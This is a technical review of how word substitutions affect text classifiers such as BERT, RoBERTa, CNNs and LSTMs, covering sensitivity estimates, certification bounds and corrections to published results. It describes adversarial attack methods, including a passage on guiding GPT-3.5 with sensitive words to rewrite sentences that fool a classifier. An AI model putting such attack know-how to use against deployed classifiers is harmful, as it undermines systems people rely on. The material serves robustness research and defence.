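Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 language tasks, using at least 150 texts for most of them. The language model XLNet generated ten replacements for each group of words. For most tasks, a trained version of RoBERTa, an improved relative of BERT, scored the resulting texts. A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible groups, so they tested only runs of up to eight neighbouring tokens and combinations of segments formed by dividing the text into seven equal parts. This limited the number of groups to at most 8n + 256, or 416 for a 20-word sentence, which has about a million possible groups.

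Leaving groups out can only lower the maximum, so the method gives a lower bound on block sensitivity. Sampling error tends to raise the estimate, because a maximum over variances estimated from ten refills tends to select overestimates. On 20 short reviews, Hahn and colleagues could also try every group. Leaving groups out lowered the average estimate from 1.59 to 1.35, but the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.95.

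Sentiment and other simple classification tasks had low averages, mostly below 3 per text. The highest averages came from tasks that require reasoning, such as RTE, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one RTE example, a passage about Steve Jobs leaving Apple implies that he worked there. Replacing the words in any one of five separate groups could break the implication.

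Block sensitivity also predicted where simple models do badly. Its correlation with a model's improvement over always guessing the most common class was −0.71 for averaged word vectors and −0.82 for a BiLSTM, but only −0.05 for RoBERTa. The sensitive film reviews were those that mixed positive and negative phrases, and a review's length made no measurable difference to its sensitivity.

The estimates depend on RoBERTa labelling unusual refills correctly, so Hahn and colleagues had people label a sample of them. Sensitivities based on the human labels correlated with the original estimates at 0.85 for sentiment and 0.91 for RTE. People also judged 11% to 18% of the refills to make no sense, so some of the measured variation comes from unrealistic texts.

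### Estimating word sensitivity at scale

With ten refills for each of 416 groups, a 20-word sentence needs about 4,000 classifier runs. *SMAB* (Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by considering only single words and pooling the results over a whole dataset. It uses a multi-armed bandit, a procedure that divides a limited number of trials among many options and favours those that have given good results so far.

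At each step, SMAB picks a word, usually one that has changed labels before but sometimes one with few trials. A language model replaces the word ten times in the sentences that contain it, and the classifier labels the new versions. The trial counts as a success if any label changes, and the word's global sensitivity is roughly the share of its trials that succeed. This rule probably favours common words, because they appear in more sentences where a label can change. The procedure runs for 200,000 steps and doesn't need correct labels or access to the classifier's weights.

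Pandey and colleagues tested SMAB on about 35,000 template-generated tweets about airlines. SMAB gave 104 words a sensitivity above 0.9, and replacing about 83 of them changed a label in at least one test sentence. One random-looking user name scored 0.93, although changing it should make no difference to the label. The score may reflect a flaw in the classifier or an error in the estimate.

They also used the scores to guide attacks in which a language model rewrites a sentence so that the same model misclassifies the new version. Telling GPT-3.5 which two words were most sensitive raised the success rate to 52.1%, from 36.5% with the best ordinary instruction. The gains were much smaller for Llama-2-7B (60.2% to 61.7%) and Qwen-2.5-7B (36.7% to 37.2%).

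SMAB changes one word at a time, so it does not estimate block sensitivity. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", it would record no success for "gorgeous", although that word belongs to the phrase that decides the label.

### Noise stability

Noise stability measures how a function's output responds when any number of its inputs can change at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the version for bits, which flips each bit independently with probability η and records how often the output changes. Any Boolean function is a weighted sum of products of bits, and the degree of a product is the number of bits in it. The noise multiplies a product of degree j by (1 − 2η)^j on average, so higher-degree terms shrink more. With η = 5%, a function that copies one bit changes its output 5% of the time. The parity of 20 bits, for which the factor is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, changes 44% of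 the time.

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, apply the idea to the continuous vectors that neural networks process. Let X be a list of independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Z be another such list, independent of X. The noisy copy of X is Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is the correlation between the two. The noise stability of f is

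Stab_ρ(f) = E[f(X) f(Y)],

the average product of the two outputs. It has an expansion by degree, as in the case of bits:

Stab_ρ(f) = W₀ + ρW₁ + ρ²W₂ + ρ³W₃ + …,

where Wⱼ is the total squared weight of the terms of degree j. The terms are now Hermite polynomials, which play the role that products of bits play for Boolean functions. The weights W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on add up to the average of f(X)².

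High stability therefore leaves little room for high-degree terms. Scale f so that the weights add up to 1, and suppose that its stability is at least 1 − δ. Let τ be the total weight at degree T or higher. The noise multiplies this part by at most ρ^T and the rest by at most 1, so

1 − δ ≤ (1 − τ) + ρ^T τ, and hence τ ≤ δ/(1 − ρ^T).

To guarantee that τ is at most ε, it is enough that δ/(1 − ρ^T) ≤ ε, which is the same as

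ρ^T ≤ 1 − δ/ε.

Because log ρ is negative, this means T ≥ log(1 − δ/ε)/log ρ. The lemma in the main text of Haris and colleagues has the logarithm with the opposite sign, so every positive T would satisfy it, but the proof in their appendix gives the form above. For example, with ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the condition is 0.9^T ≤ 0.8. The smallest whole number T that satisfies this is 3, so at most 10% of the weight lies at degree 3 or higher.

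A classifier that gives nearly every input the same score is very stable simply because almost all its weight is in the constant term W₀, so it is better to subtract the average score first. Degree counts the coordinates of word vectors, including their powers, so a term of degree 3 may involve three words or three coordinates of a single word. A term that joins T different words has degree at least T, so a small tail rules out strong terms of that kind, but a large tail does not show that such terms exist.

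Haris and colleagues also calculate the stability of single layers. In an attention layer with random weights and very long vectors, each position copies one randomly chosen token. The stability is proportional to ρ times the probability that the noise does not change which token is copied. Noise therefore affects both the values and the attention weights, as word replacements do.

### Measurements on transformers

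Haris and colleagues used the average size of the gradient to measure how strongly each of 256 tokens influenced the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. Only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. They calculated that Friedgut's theorem, a 1998 result based on average sensitivity, would have given an upper bound of 1,024 such tokens.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the influences add up to the total, so at most ten tokens can hold a tenth each, and the inputs had only 256 tokens. The concentration of influence matters more. Most words have little effect on average, so random replacements will mostly miss the influential ones, while an attacker can look for them. The first and last tokens had the most influence, but BERT and RoBERTa normally place special markers there, which an attacker cannot replace with synonyms.

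They also calculated upper limits on the weight at degree 15 and above. The total influence equals W₁ + 2W₂ + 3W₃ + …, so dividing it by 15 gives one limit. They calculated a second limit from noise stability, using the inequality for τ.

| Model | Limit from average sensitivity | Limit from noise stability | First limit divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.02 | 9.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 6 |
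| Gemma | 0.043 | 0.0157 | 2.7 |
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 |

Noise stability gives the tighter upper limit on the tail weights for all four models, though the true weights could be much smaller. These limits suggest that terms joining 15 or more tokens matter little on average, but most of the joint substitutions that fool a classifier involve far fewer words.

Gaussian noise on word vectors is also a poor model of word substitution. It moves every vector slightly, usually to a point that matches no word, whereas a joint substitution moves a few vectors a long way and leaves the rest unchanged. The training method in the same work comes closer, because it keeps each token with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and otherwise replaces it with one drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. But random tokens are rarely synonyms, and Haris and colleagues used the method to make transformers learn faster.

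### Average and worst case

Drawing replacements from the substitution sets themselves avoids this mismatch. Yang and colleagues did this, replacing up to a quarter of each review's words, and found that BERT withstands most random combinations on about nine in ten IMDB reviews, although a search could find a combination that defeats it on about as many. With 5,000 draws per review, the estimated share of harmless combinations has a 99.5% probability of being within 2.5 percentage points of the true share, regardless of how many texts are allowed.

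The short MR reviews show the same gap. For 90.97% of these reviews, BERT kept the correct label on more than 90% of the allowed texts, and the BiLSTM did so for 79.22%. Yet the search found a damaging combination of substitutions for 65.0% of the reviews BERT had classified correctly and for 74.4% of those the BiLSTM had.

These percentages understate the contrast, because almost all the random texts contain many replacements. If every word in a 215-word review has five alternatives, more than nine in ten of the allowed texts replace the maximum of 53 words. BERT usually withstands that many random changes but fails after four or five deliberately chosen ones.

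Such a gap can arise even if the replacements don't interact, because the effects of random replacements partly cancel. Suppose the margin is 2.0 and each random replacement raises or lowers it by 0.1 with equal probability. After 53 replacements, the total change has a standard deviation of about 0.73, so the margin falls below zero in only about 0.3% of draws. An attacker who picks only replacements that lower the margin needs 21 to bring it below zero. If a few words have much larger effects than the rest, four or five may be enough.

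Random testing can also miss damaging combinations even when there are huge numbers of them. If one allowed text in a million changes the label, 5,000 draws have a 0.5% chance of including one. A review with 10³⁰ allowed texts would still have 10²⁴ damaging ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that many of these are ordinary errors of generalisation that a writer choosing freely among synonyms could also trigger. In their view, this explains why BERT performs well under natural variation but badly against an adversary.

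When the budget k is small, trying every allowed combination of substitutions is a practical way to determine whether a text is robust, because for a fixed k the number of allowed texts grows only polynomially with the length. Besides the short reviews, Yang and colleagues ran this check on IMDB and on SNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The table gives the share of texts that withstood every allowed combination.

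| Task and classifier | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | too slow |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | too slow |
| SNLI, BERT | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | 43.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |

With the same limit on the number of changed words, BERT withstood every combination of substitutions on a larger share of the long IMDB reviews than of the short MR reviews. With a limit of two words, the shares were 74.1% and 60%. The averaging bound would lead us to expect a difference in this direction because each word has less weight in a longer text, although BERT is not the kind of model that the bound describes.

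The SNLI results are much worse, and BERT does worse than the BiLSTM. The sentence being altered has only about eight words, and the task resembles RTE, where Hahn and colleagues found that many small changes alter the true answer. Some SNLI failures may therefore be correct predictions, because a supposed synonym changed the true label.

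## Bounding the joint effect with first and second derivatives

One way to certify a text without trying every combination of replacements is to calculate an upper bound on how far any of them can lower the margin. If the bound is smaller than the margin, no joint substitution within the budget can change the label.

### Limits that depend on the number of changed words

The simplest bounds use the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of the same length differ. A function is Lipschitz for this distance if there is a constant C such that changing k words changes its output by at most C × k. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the usual Lipschitz constant applies to lists of real numbers, so results for text need a distance between texts.

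Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023), in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*, prove limits of this kind for three methods of turning a text of W words into a single vector. The first joins the word vectors end to end. The second, TF-IDF, counts how often each dictionary word occurs, divides by the length of the text and gives rare words more weight. The third, doc2vec, fits a vector to each text so that the vector helps predict the text's words.

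| Method | Limit on the movement after k replacements |
|---|---|
| Joined word vectors | D√k |
| TF-IDF | 4mvk/W |
| TF-IDF, rescaled to length 1 | proportional to √(k/W), for small k |
| doc2vec | proportional to k/W, for small k/W |

Here D is the largest distance between two word vectors, m is the number of times the text's most frequent word occurs, and v is the largest weight of any dictionary word.

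When the word vectors are joined, each replacement moves one word's block of numbers by at most D. The blocks don't overlap, so the squared distances of k replacements add up to at most kD², and the total distance is at most D√k.

For TF-IDF, a direct count gives a smaller limit than the one in the table. A replacement lowers one word's count by one and raises another's by one, which moves the vector by at most √2 × v/W. By the triangle inequality, k replacements move it by at most √2 × vk/W. This limit also doesn't depend on m, which can be as large as W if a text repeats a single word.

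The proof for doc2vec is much harder because each text's vector is the solution to its own optimisation problem. Catellier and colleagues gradually blend the original text's problem into the changed text's problem and bound how far the solution moves. When they replaced random words in IMDB reviews, the distances grew with k and shrank with W, as the limits for doc2vec and rescaled TF-IDF predict.

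Joint replacements don't necessarily do less damage than separate ones just because the distance the joined vector moves grows as √k, since the damage also depends on how the classifier processes that vector. Suppose a 100-word text has a margin of 2, and each replacement moves its word vector by a distance of 1 and lowers the margin by 0.2, with no interactions. Nine replacements are then safe, since they lower the margin by 1.8. The √k limit depends on the largest possible ratio of lost margin to distance moved. Replacing all 100 words lowers the margin by 20 and moves the joined vector by √100 = 10, so the ratio is 2 and the limit on the loss is 2√k. This equals the whole margin at k = 1, so the limit certifies no replacements.

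Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, carry a limit of this kind through a whole classifier. They count character edits, meaning insertions, deletions and replacements of single characters. Their CNN adds up its filter responses over the text instead of taking the maximum. The most that one edit can change the margin between two classes is then a product G of three factors:

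- the largest movement that one edit can cause in the character vectors;
- the total size of the filter weights, summed over the places in the filter's window;
- the distance between the two classes' weights in the final layer.

A text classified with margin m is safe against up to m/G edits, rounded down, so certifying it takes a single run of the classifier. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the most accurate model tested classified 74.8% of unchanged texts correctly. The certificate covered 38.8% of texts for one edit and 13.9% for two. Under a two-edit attack, the model classified 46.5% correctly, so its true robust accuracy for two edits lies between 13.9% and 46.5%.

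### The Growth Bound Matrix

A single constant treats every coordinate of the word vectors alike, although a network may respond strongly to some and hardly at all to others. Bouri and Saoud use a separate limit for each pair of input and output coordinates and call the resulting table a Growth Bound Matrix (GBM). Let x be the list of all the numbers in a text's word vectors, and let Fᵢ be one output of a layer. The matrix M is a GBM if

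|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ

at every point of a region that contains all the allowed inputs. The limit on the joint effect follows from the mean value theorem:

1. Write the changed input as x′ = x + δ. Somewhere on the straight line from x to x′ there is a point c where Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x) = Σⱼ (∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ)(c) × δⱼ.
2. If the region contains the whole line, no derivative at c is larger in size than Mᵢⱼ.
3. Therefore |Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|.

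Most points on the line match no real text, but the region has to include them anyway.

This first-order bound covers interactions between words without a separate term for pairs, because Mᵢⱼ still holds after other words have changed. For example, let f = u × v, where u and v lie between 0 and 1. Neither partial derivative exceeds 1, so the bound on the change in f from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 2. The actual change is 1, and it is due entirely to interaction because changing u or v alone leaves f at 0.

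The sum also splits into one part per word, so there is no need to search through combinations. For each position, the method calculates the limit for every alternative and keeps the largest. The worst case for budget k is at most the sum of the k largest of these values. A 20-word review with 8 alternatives per word needs only 160 such calculations for each output, however large k is.

Bouri and Saoud add that the largest entry of M is a Lipschitz constant. This is true if the distance between inputs is the sum of the changes in all coordinates. Their proof measures outputs by the largest change in any coordinate, and if inputs are measured the same way, the claim fails for joint changes. For f = u + v, both entries of M are 1, but raising both u and v by 1 raises f by 2. The correct constant under this measure is the largest row sum of M.

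For a CNN, the matrix comes directly from the filter weights. Let w(f, d, l) be the weight that filter f applies to coordinate d of the word at place l in its window. In this notation, the entry for filter f and coordinate d is

M(f, d) = the largest |w(f, d, l)| over all places l.

This works because the slopes of the usual activation functions, ReLU and tanh, never exceed 1, and max-pooling passes on only one window's response. The entry is the same for every word in the text.

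Adding up these entries over all replaced words gives a valid but often loose limit, because a pooled response can't change by more than the largest change in any single window, and a window holds only three to five words. Suppose each of ten replacements can change a filter's response by at most 0.1. The GBM limit is 1.0, but with a three-word window the pooled response can change by at most 0.3.

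The matrix also covers only the filters' outputs, not the class scores that the final layer calculates from them. To certify a label, we would have to multiply each output's limit by the difference between the two classes' weights for that output, add up the results, and compare the total with the margin.

### Adding a second-order term

The Smooth Growth Bound Tensor (S-GBT) of Bouri and colleagues extends the matrix to second derivatives. A tensor here is a table with three indices, whose entries satisfy

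|∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ| ≤ Tᵢⱼₖ

throughout the region. The indices j and k may belong to two different words or to the same one. Taylor's theorem states that, for some point ξ on the line from x to x′,

Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x) = Σⱼ (∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ)(x) × δⱼ + ½ Σⱼₖ (∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ)(ξ) × δⱼδₖ.

The first derivatives are those at the original text x, and only the second derivatives come from an unknown point. Bouri and colleagues then replace both with their limits, which gives

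|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

This inequality is true, but it can't give a tighter bound than GBM. Its first sum is the full GBM bound, which already limits the change by itself, and its second sum is never negative.

A second-order bound helps if its first sum uses the derivatives at the actual text. For example, the product u × v has first derivatives of zero at (0, 0), and its two mixed second derivatives are 1. Taylor's theorem with these local derivatives gives 0 + ½(1 + 1) = 1, which equals the true change. The GBM bound is 2, and the published sum is 3.

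To make the same comparison for a classifier, suppose a text has a margin of 2, and each replacement would lower it by at most a = 0.2 if the slope stayed as it is at the original text. Let b = 0.02 be the limit on curvature for each ordered pair of replaced words, including each word paired with itself. With k replacements there are k² such pairs, so the quadratic term is k²b/2.

The first-order bound needs a slope that is valid everywhere between the original and the changed text. Each of the k changes can raise a word's slope by b, so the slope may reach a + kb, and the bound is k(a + kb).

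| Calculation | Limit on the loss of margin | Words certified | Limit at that number | Limit with one more word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local slope plus curvature | ka + k²b/2 | 7 | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Regional slope only | k(a + kb) | 6 | 1.92 | 2.38 |
| Regional slope plus curvature, as published | k(a + kb) + k²b/2 | 5 | 1.75 | 2.28 |

The first calculation gives a tighter bound than the second because the slope grows gradually, from *a* at the original text to at most *a* + *kb* at the changed one, so its average is at most *a* + *kb*/2. The regional bound uses the steepest slope for the whole distance. The published form does the same and then adds the growth of the slope again.

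At k = 7, the quadratic term is 0.49. Pairs of different words make up 42 of the 49 ordered pairs and contribute 0.42, and within-word curvature contributes the other 0.07. The calculation assumes that all these terms lower the margin, although some interactions in a real text would raise it.

Curvature terms grow with the square of k, so a first-order bound can be better for large k if the slope is bounded everywhere. Suppose the slope never exceeds 0.25 and the margin is 4. The local calculation, which includes curvature, certifies 12 words, while the bound on the slope alone certifies 15. Both methods give valid upper bounds on the joint effect, so one can calculate both and use the smaller bound.

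### CNNs and the maximum

For a CNN, Bouri and colleagues derive the tensor from the same weights as the matrix. In the notation used above, the entry for filter f and coordinates d and e is

T(f, d, e) = M(f, d) × M(f, e) × the largest |φ″|,

where φ is the activation function. For tanh, the largest second derivative is 4/(3√3), or about 0.77.

The tensor therefore contains only information already in the matrix. If A is the GBM limit for a filter, the quadratic term is ½ × 0.77 × A², and the published second-order limit is A + 0.385A². A filter with A = 1 has a limit of 1 under GBM and 1.385 under S-GBT. The formula also assigns curvature to words at opposite ends of a review, even though they never share a window.

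Taylor's theorem requires a smooth function, and max-pooling isn't smooth because its slope jumps whenever a different window becomes the strongest. The proof for the CNN assumes that the strongest window stays the same near the given text, but a word replacement can be large enough to change which window is strongest.

For example, ignoring the activation function, suppose a filter responds with 1.0 to one phrase and 0.7 to another. Two replacements in the second phrase each raise its response by 0.3. Either one alone brings that response to 1.0, which leaves the pooled value unchanged, but both together bring it to 1.3 and raise the pooled value by 0.3. At the original text, the first derivatives for these two words are zero because their phrase isn't the strongest, and all second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The sharper bound, with local slopes, would therefore allow no change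 and could certify a text whose classification changes when both words are replaced.

The published inequality still holds with max-pooling, but only because its first sum is already a bound on its own. Bouri and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they note that the second derivatives of a CNN with ReLU and max-pooling are zero almost everywhere, and they recommend smooth activations with average pooling. However, the CNN in their own derivation uses tanh, which is smooth, but keeps max-pooling.

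### LSTMs and the last word

An LSTM's derivatives depend on its current state, so the limits take more work. At each word, the cell receives the word's vector v, the previous output h and the previous memory c. It calculates the new memory and output as

new memory = forget gate × c + input gate × candidate,
new output = output gate × tanh(new memory).

The candidate is the new content that the cell may store. Bouri and Saoud first find the lowest and highest value of each gate's input. From these they derive ranges for the gates, their slopes and the memory, then combine them by the rules of differentiation to get a range for each derivative. The derivative with respect to the old memory, for instance, is the output gate times the forget gate times the slope of tanh at the new memory. The largest absolute value in each derivative's range becomes the entry in M.

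The second-order version repeats this for pairs of inputs. Its six blocks cover the pairs v–v, v–h, v–c, h–h, h–c and c–c. The v–c block should describe how the current word changes the effect of what the memory has retained from earlier words.

The published formulas leave out part of this effect. Differentiating the product "forget gate × c" with respect to a coordinate of v and then c gives the slope of the forget gate. The formulas omit this term from the second derivative of the memory, and they omit a similar term for the output gate from the v–c block. In the earlier LSTM example, the whole interaction came from the product of the forget gate and c. Without these terms, the tensor is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the second derivatives.

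Even a corrected tensor would cover little of the text, because both methods calculate bounds for the last cell only. In a BiLSTM, this is the forward cell that reads the last word and the backward cell that reads the first. The tensor entries for each cell link the coordinates of the word it reads to one another and to a summary of the other words, so no entry links two individual words, such as the fifth and the twelfth.

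A limit for the whole text would have to account for how each change passes through all the later cells. If every cell could enlarge a change in its state by a factor of 1.1, the change could grow almost 14,000-fold over 100 words, while a factor of 0.9 would shrink it to 0.003% of its original size. Because the cells share their weights, reducing the last cell's limits during training also affects the other cells, but it doesn't certify the whole text.

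### Using the limits as training penalties

Both methods add their limits to the quantity that training minimises. If L is the ordinary classification loss, GBM minimises

(1 − β) × L + β × Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ,

and S-GBT minimises

L + β × Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ + γ × Σᵢⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ.

The constants β and γ set the strength of the penalties. One pass through the IMDB training reviews took 25 seconds for a BiLSTM with GBM training, compared with 4 minutes 53 seconds with interval bound propagation (IBP).

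For a CNN, the second penalty is a function of the first matrix, M. Each entry of T is 0.77 times a product of two entries of M, so a filter's entries in T sum to 0.77 times the square of its row sum in M. The S-GBT penalty therefore penalizes filters with large weights more heavily. It can't reduce interactions between words without also changing the first-order limits.

Smaller entries in M don't necessarily mean a more stable classifier. In a ReLU network, halving all the filter weights and biases and doubling the weights of the final layer halves every entry of M but leaves every class score unchanged for every text. Both methods use weight decay, a mild general penalty on large weights, which discourages this rescaling but doesn't rule it out. Bouri and Saoud report that GBM training reduced the sum of the entries from 10,475 to 4,010 for a CNN and from 96.5 to 45.3 for a BiLSTM. Some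 of that reduction could come from rescaling. The constant G of Abad Rocamora and colleagues includes the final layer, so rescaling doesn't affect it.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested whether penalising a limit produces usable certificates. They trained CNNs on SST-2, a collection of short film reviews, with penalties of different strengths on G. The table gives their results for one distance measure and a single character edit.

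| Training | Accuracy on unchanged texts | G | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87.2% | 129.1 | 0.0% |
| Weak penalty | 86.2% | 37.7 | 0.0% |
| Medium penalty | 81.6% | 8.8 | 0.1% |
| Strong penalty | 57.5% | 0.1 | 34.1% |
| Every layer divided by its own limit | 66.6% | 1.0 | 7.2% |

The medium penalty reduced G by 93%, but almost no predictions could be certified because the margins were still too small compared with G. A large fall in a sensitivity limit can therefore leave certified accuracy near zero. The strong penalty produced a classifier that was easy to certify but of little use, since it was barely more accurate than always giving the same answer, which would score 55.7%. These results are for arbitrary character edits, a harder test than near-synonyms, so the figures for word replacement could be better.

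### GBM under attack

Bouri and Saoud trained CNNs and BiLSTMs on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topic classes. They attacked each model with PWWS, which replaces words one at a time, and with a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation (PSO), which both search with a population of changed texts. GBM had the highest accuracy of the methods in their table under every attack. On IMDB, its lead over the best older defence was 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points under PWWS and the genetic attack, and more than 8 points under PSO. With GBM, accuracy on unchanged reviews was 90.2% for the CNN and 89.6% for the BiLSTM, slightly higher than with ordinary training.

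The table leaves out a stronger competitor, the method in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022). The table's rows for ordinary training and four older defences are identical to those in a table in that paper. The omitted method moves each word's vector towards those of its synonyms and away from those of randomly chosen words. In the first-order bound, this reduces the movement δ, whereas GBM keeps the word vectors fixed and reduces M. On IMDB, the CNN trained with the omitted method scored 81.1% under PWWS and 81.4% under the genetic attack, against 76.3% and 76.6% for GBM. GBM was ahead under PSO, with 84.3% against 81.1%. The S-GBT table repeats the older rows and also leaves out this method.

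GBM's highest score came from a test with BERT. Bouri and Saoud attacked 500 IMDB reviews with TextFooler, which takes its replacements from counter-fitted word vectors. GBM kept 90.6% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for Text-CRS, a defence that randomly alters the text, and 10.3% for undefended BERT. With 500 reviews, sampling error is about 2.6 points either way for GBM and 3.2 for Text-CRS, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

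However, the bound does not cover BERT. Bouri and Saoud derive matrices for LSTMs, CNNs and S4, a network that updates its state by linear rules, but not for attention. They describe BERT as a frozen first stage that supplies vectors to a BiLSTM or CNN. Replacing one word changes BERT's output vectors at every position, by amounts that the substitution set doesn't limit. The 90.6% is therefore evidence that this combination resists TextFooler, but the inequality does not guarantee its robustness to word substitutions.

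The 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" that Bouri and Saoud report for GBM on IMDB is accuracy under attack, like the 90.7% for S-GBT. The 84.3% comes from the PSO column for the BiLSTM, as does the IBP figure, which is 16.7 points lower. For networks trained with GBM or S-GBT, the published results include accuracy on unchanged texts and under attack, but not the number of texts for which the derived limit is smaller than the margin.

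### Recalculating the S-GBT results

The S-GBT table shows large gains over GBM, but its figures under attack exclude texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. As a share of all texts, the result for the Yahoo CNN under PWWS is about 56% (63.3% × 88.6%). This figure is approximate because the accuracy on unchanged texts comes from the full test set, while the attack used a sample of 1,000.

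| Task and network | Method | Unchanged texts | PWWS | Genetic | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | GBM, as reported | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| | S-GBT, as reported | 79.4% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 92.3% |
| | S-GBT, all texts | 79.4% | 64% | 66% | 73% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | GBM, as reported | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| | S-GBT, as reported | 88.4% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| | S-GBT, all texts | 88.4% | 76% | 76% | 82% |
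| Yahoo, CNN | GBM, as reported | 72.8% | 66.2% | 66.1% | 67.3% |
| | S-GBT, as reported | 63.3% | 88.6% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| | S-GBT, all texts | 63.3% | 56% | 56% | 57% |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM | GBM, as reported | 73.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| | S-GBT, as reported | 66.4% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| | S-GBT, all texts | 66.4% | 58% | 58% | 60% |

The comparison depends on whether GBM's figures include texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Bouri and Saoud write that they attacked 1,000 randomly sampled test texts, and they define the measure as accuracy under a specific attack. This suggests that they counted all the sampled texts, but they don't state this in the main text or the appendix. If they did count them all, GBM is better than S-GBT in all twelve comparisons, by 10 points for the Yahoo CNN under PWWS and by less than 1 point for the IMDB BiLSTM under the same attack.

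If GBM's figures also cover only texts that were originally classified correctly, they must be multiplied in the same way. GBM's figure for the Yahoo CNN under PWWS would then fall to about 48%, and S-GBT would have higher accuracy in nine of the twelve comparisons. GBM would still have higher accuracy in all three comparisons for the IMDB CNN, where accuracy on unchanged reviews was almost 11 points lower with S-GBT training than with GBM.

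The S-GBT results have other inconsistencies. The table lists gains of 5.7 and 15.8 points for the CNNs under PWWS, but the scores in it differ by 4.0 and 22.4 points. Both listed gains would be correct if S-GBT had scored 82.0%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 82.0% as the best PWWS result for the BiLSTM on IMDB, but the table lists that result as 86.1%. The CNNs are also defined with different activation functions, ReLU for GBM and tanh for S-GBT, so the second-order penalty may not be the only difference between the two methods.

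### Did the curvature penalty block interactions?

Bouri and colleagues attribute the gains to interactions between word replacements. They argue that PSO searches many combinations at once and can find replacements that reinforce each other, whereas PWWS works word by word. If so, limiting the second derivatives would help most against PSO, and the largest reported gain, 23.4 points for the Yahoo CNN, is under PSO.

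But the gains under the other attacks are almost as large. For the same network, the reported S-GBT and GBM figures differ by 22.4 points under PWWS and 22.9 under the genetic attack. The BiLSTM on IMDB gains more under PWWS (9.3 points) than under PSO (8.1). Only the IMDB CNN fits the argument well, with gains of 4.0 points under PWWS and 8.0 under PSO.

PSO was also the weaker attack on these networks. GBM and S-GBT were both more accurate under PSO than under PWWS, by up to 12 points, on both tasks and with both architectures. If PSO had found damaging combinations that PWWS missed, accuracy should have been lower under PSO. GBM, which has no second-order penalty, already had its largest lead over older defences under PSO.

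On the S4 network, however, GBM kept 49.4% accuracy under PWWS but only 42.6% under PSO. Without any defence, the Yahoo networks also had lower accuracy under PSO than under PWWS, with 4.9% against 6.8% for the CNN and 6.5% against 12.2% for the BiLSTM. PSO can therefore be the stronger attack, but interactions need not be the reason. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet and PSO takes them from HowNet, so the difference may come from the available words as well as from the search.

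To separate these explanations, one could run both searches on the same substitution sets and calculate the four-margin interaction for the same pairs of replacements in networks trained with and without the second-order penalty. If the penalty works as Bouri and colleagues propose, the interactions should shrink more than the single-word effects do.

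## Why the worst combination is hard to find and when greedy search works

An upper bound on the joint effect can be far larger than the damage any allowed text would do. Knowing the exact worst case requires finding the most damaging allowed text. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) treat this as an optimisation problem. They ask when greedy search, which repeatedly makes the single most damaging change, comes close to the worst case.

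### The search problem

Pick a wrong class c. For a set P of word positions, let F(P) be the largest increase in the score of c that an attacker can achieve by changing words only at positions in P. The attacker's problem is to

maximise F(P) over all sets P with at most k positions.

F is zero for the empty set, and it can't fall when P grows, because the attacker may leave any word unchanged. With two classes, the score of c can be its lead over the correct class, and the label then changes when F(P) exceeds the margin. With more classes, the attacker can target each wrong class in turn.

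Finding the worst combination of substitutions is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve many famous problems for which no fast method is known. The proof starts from one of these, subset sum, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target t. Each word gets a vector containing one number from the list, and its only alternative gets a vector containing zero. The classifier adds up the numbers and gives class c the score −(sum − t)². This score reaches zero, its highest possible value, exactly when the numbers of the unchanged words add up to t, so an attacker who could always find the best combination could also solve subset sum.

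For example, suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 9 and 15, with a target sum of 19 and a budget of two replacements. Greedy search first replaces the 15, which lowers the sum from 35 to 20. It then stops, because any further replacement would move the sum farther from 19. Replacing the 7 and the 9 gives exactly 19, but greedy search misses this solution because either replacement alone leaves the sum farther from 19 than replacing the 15 does.

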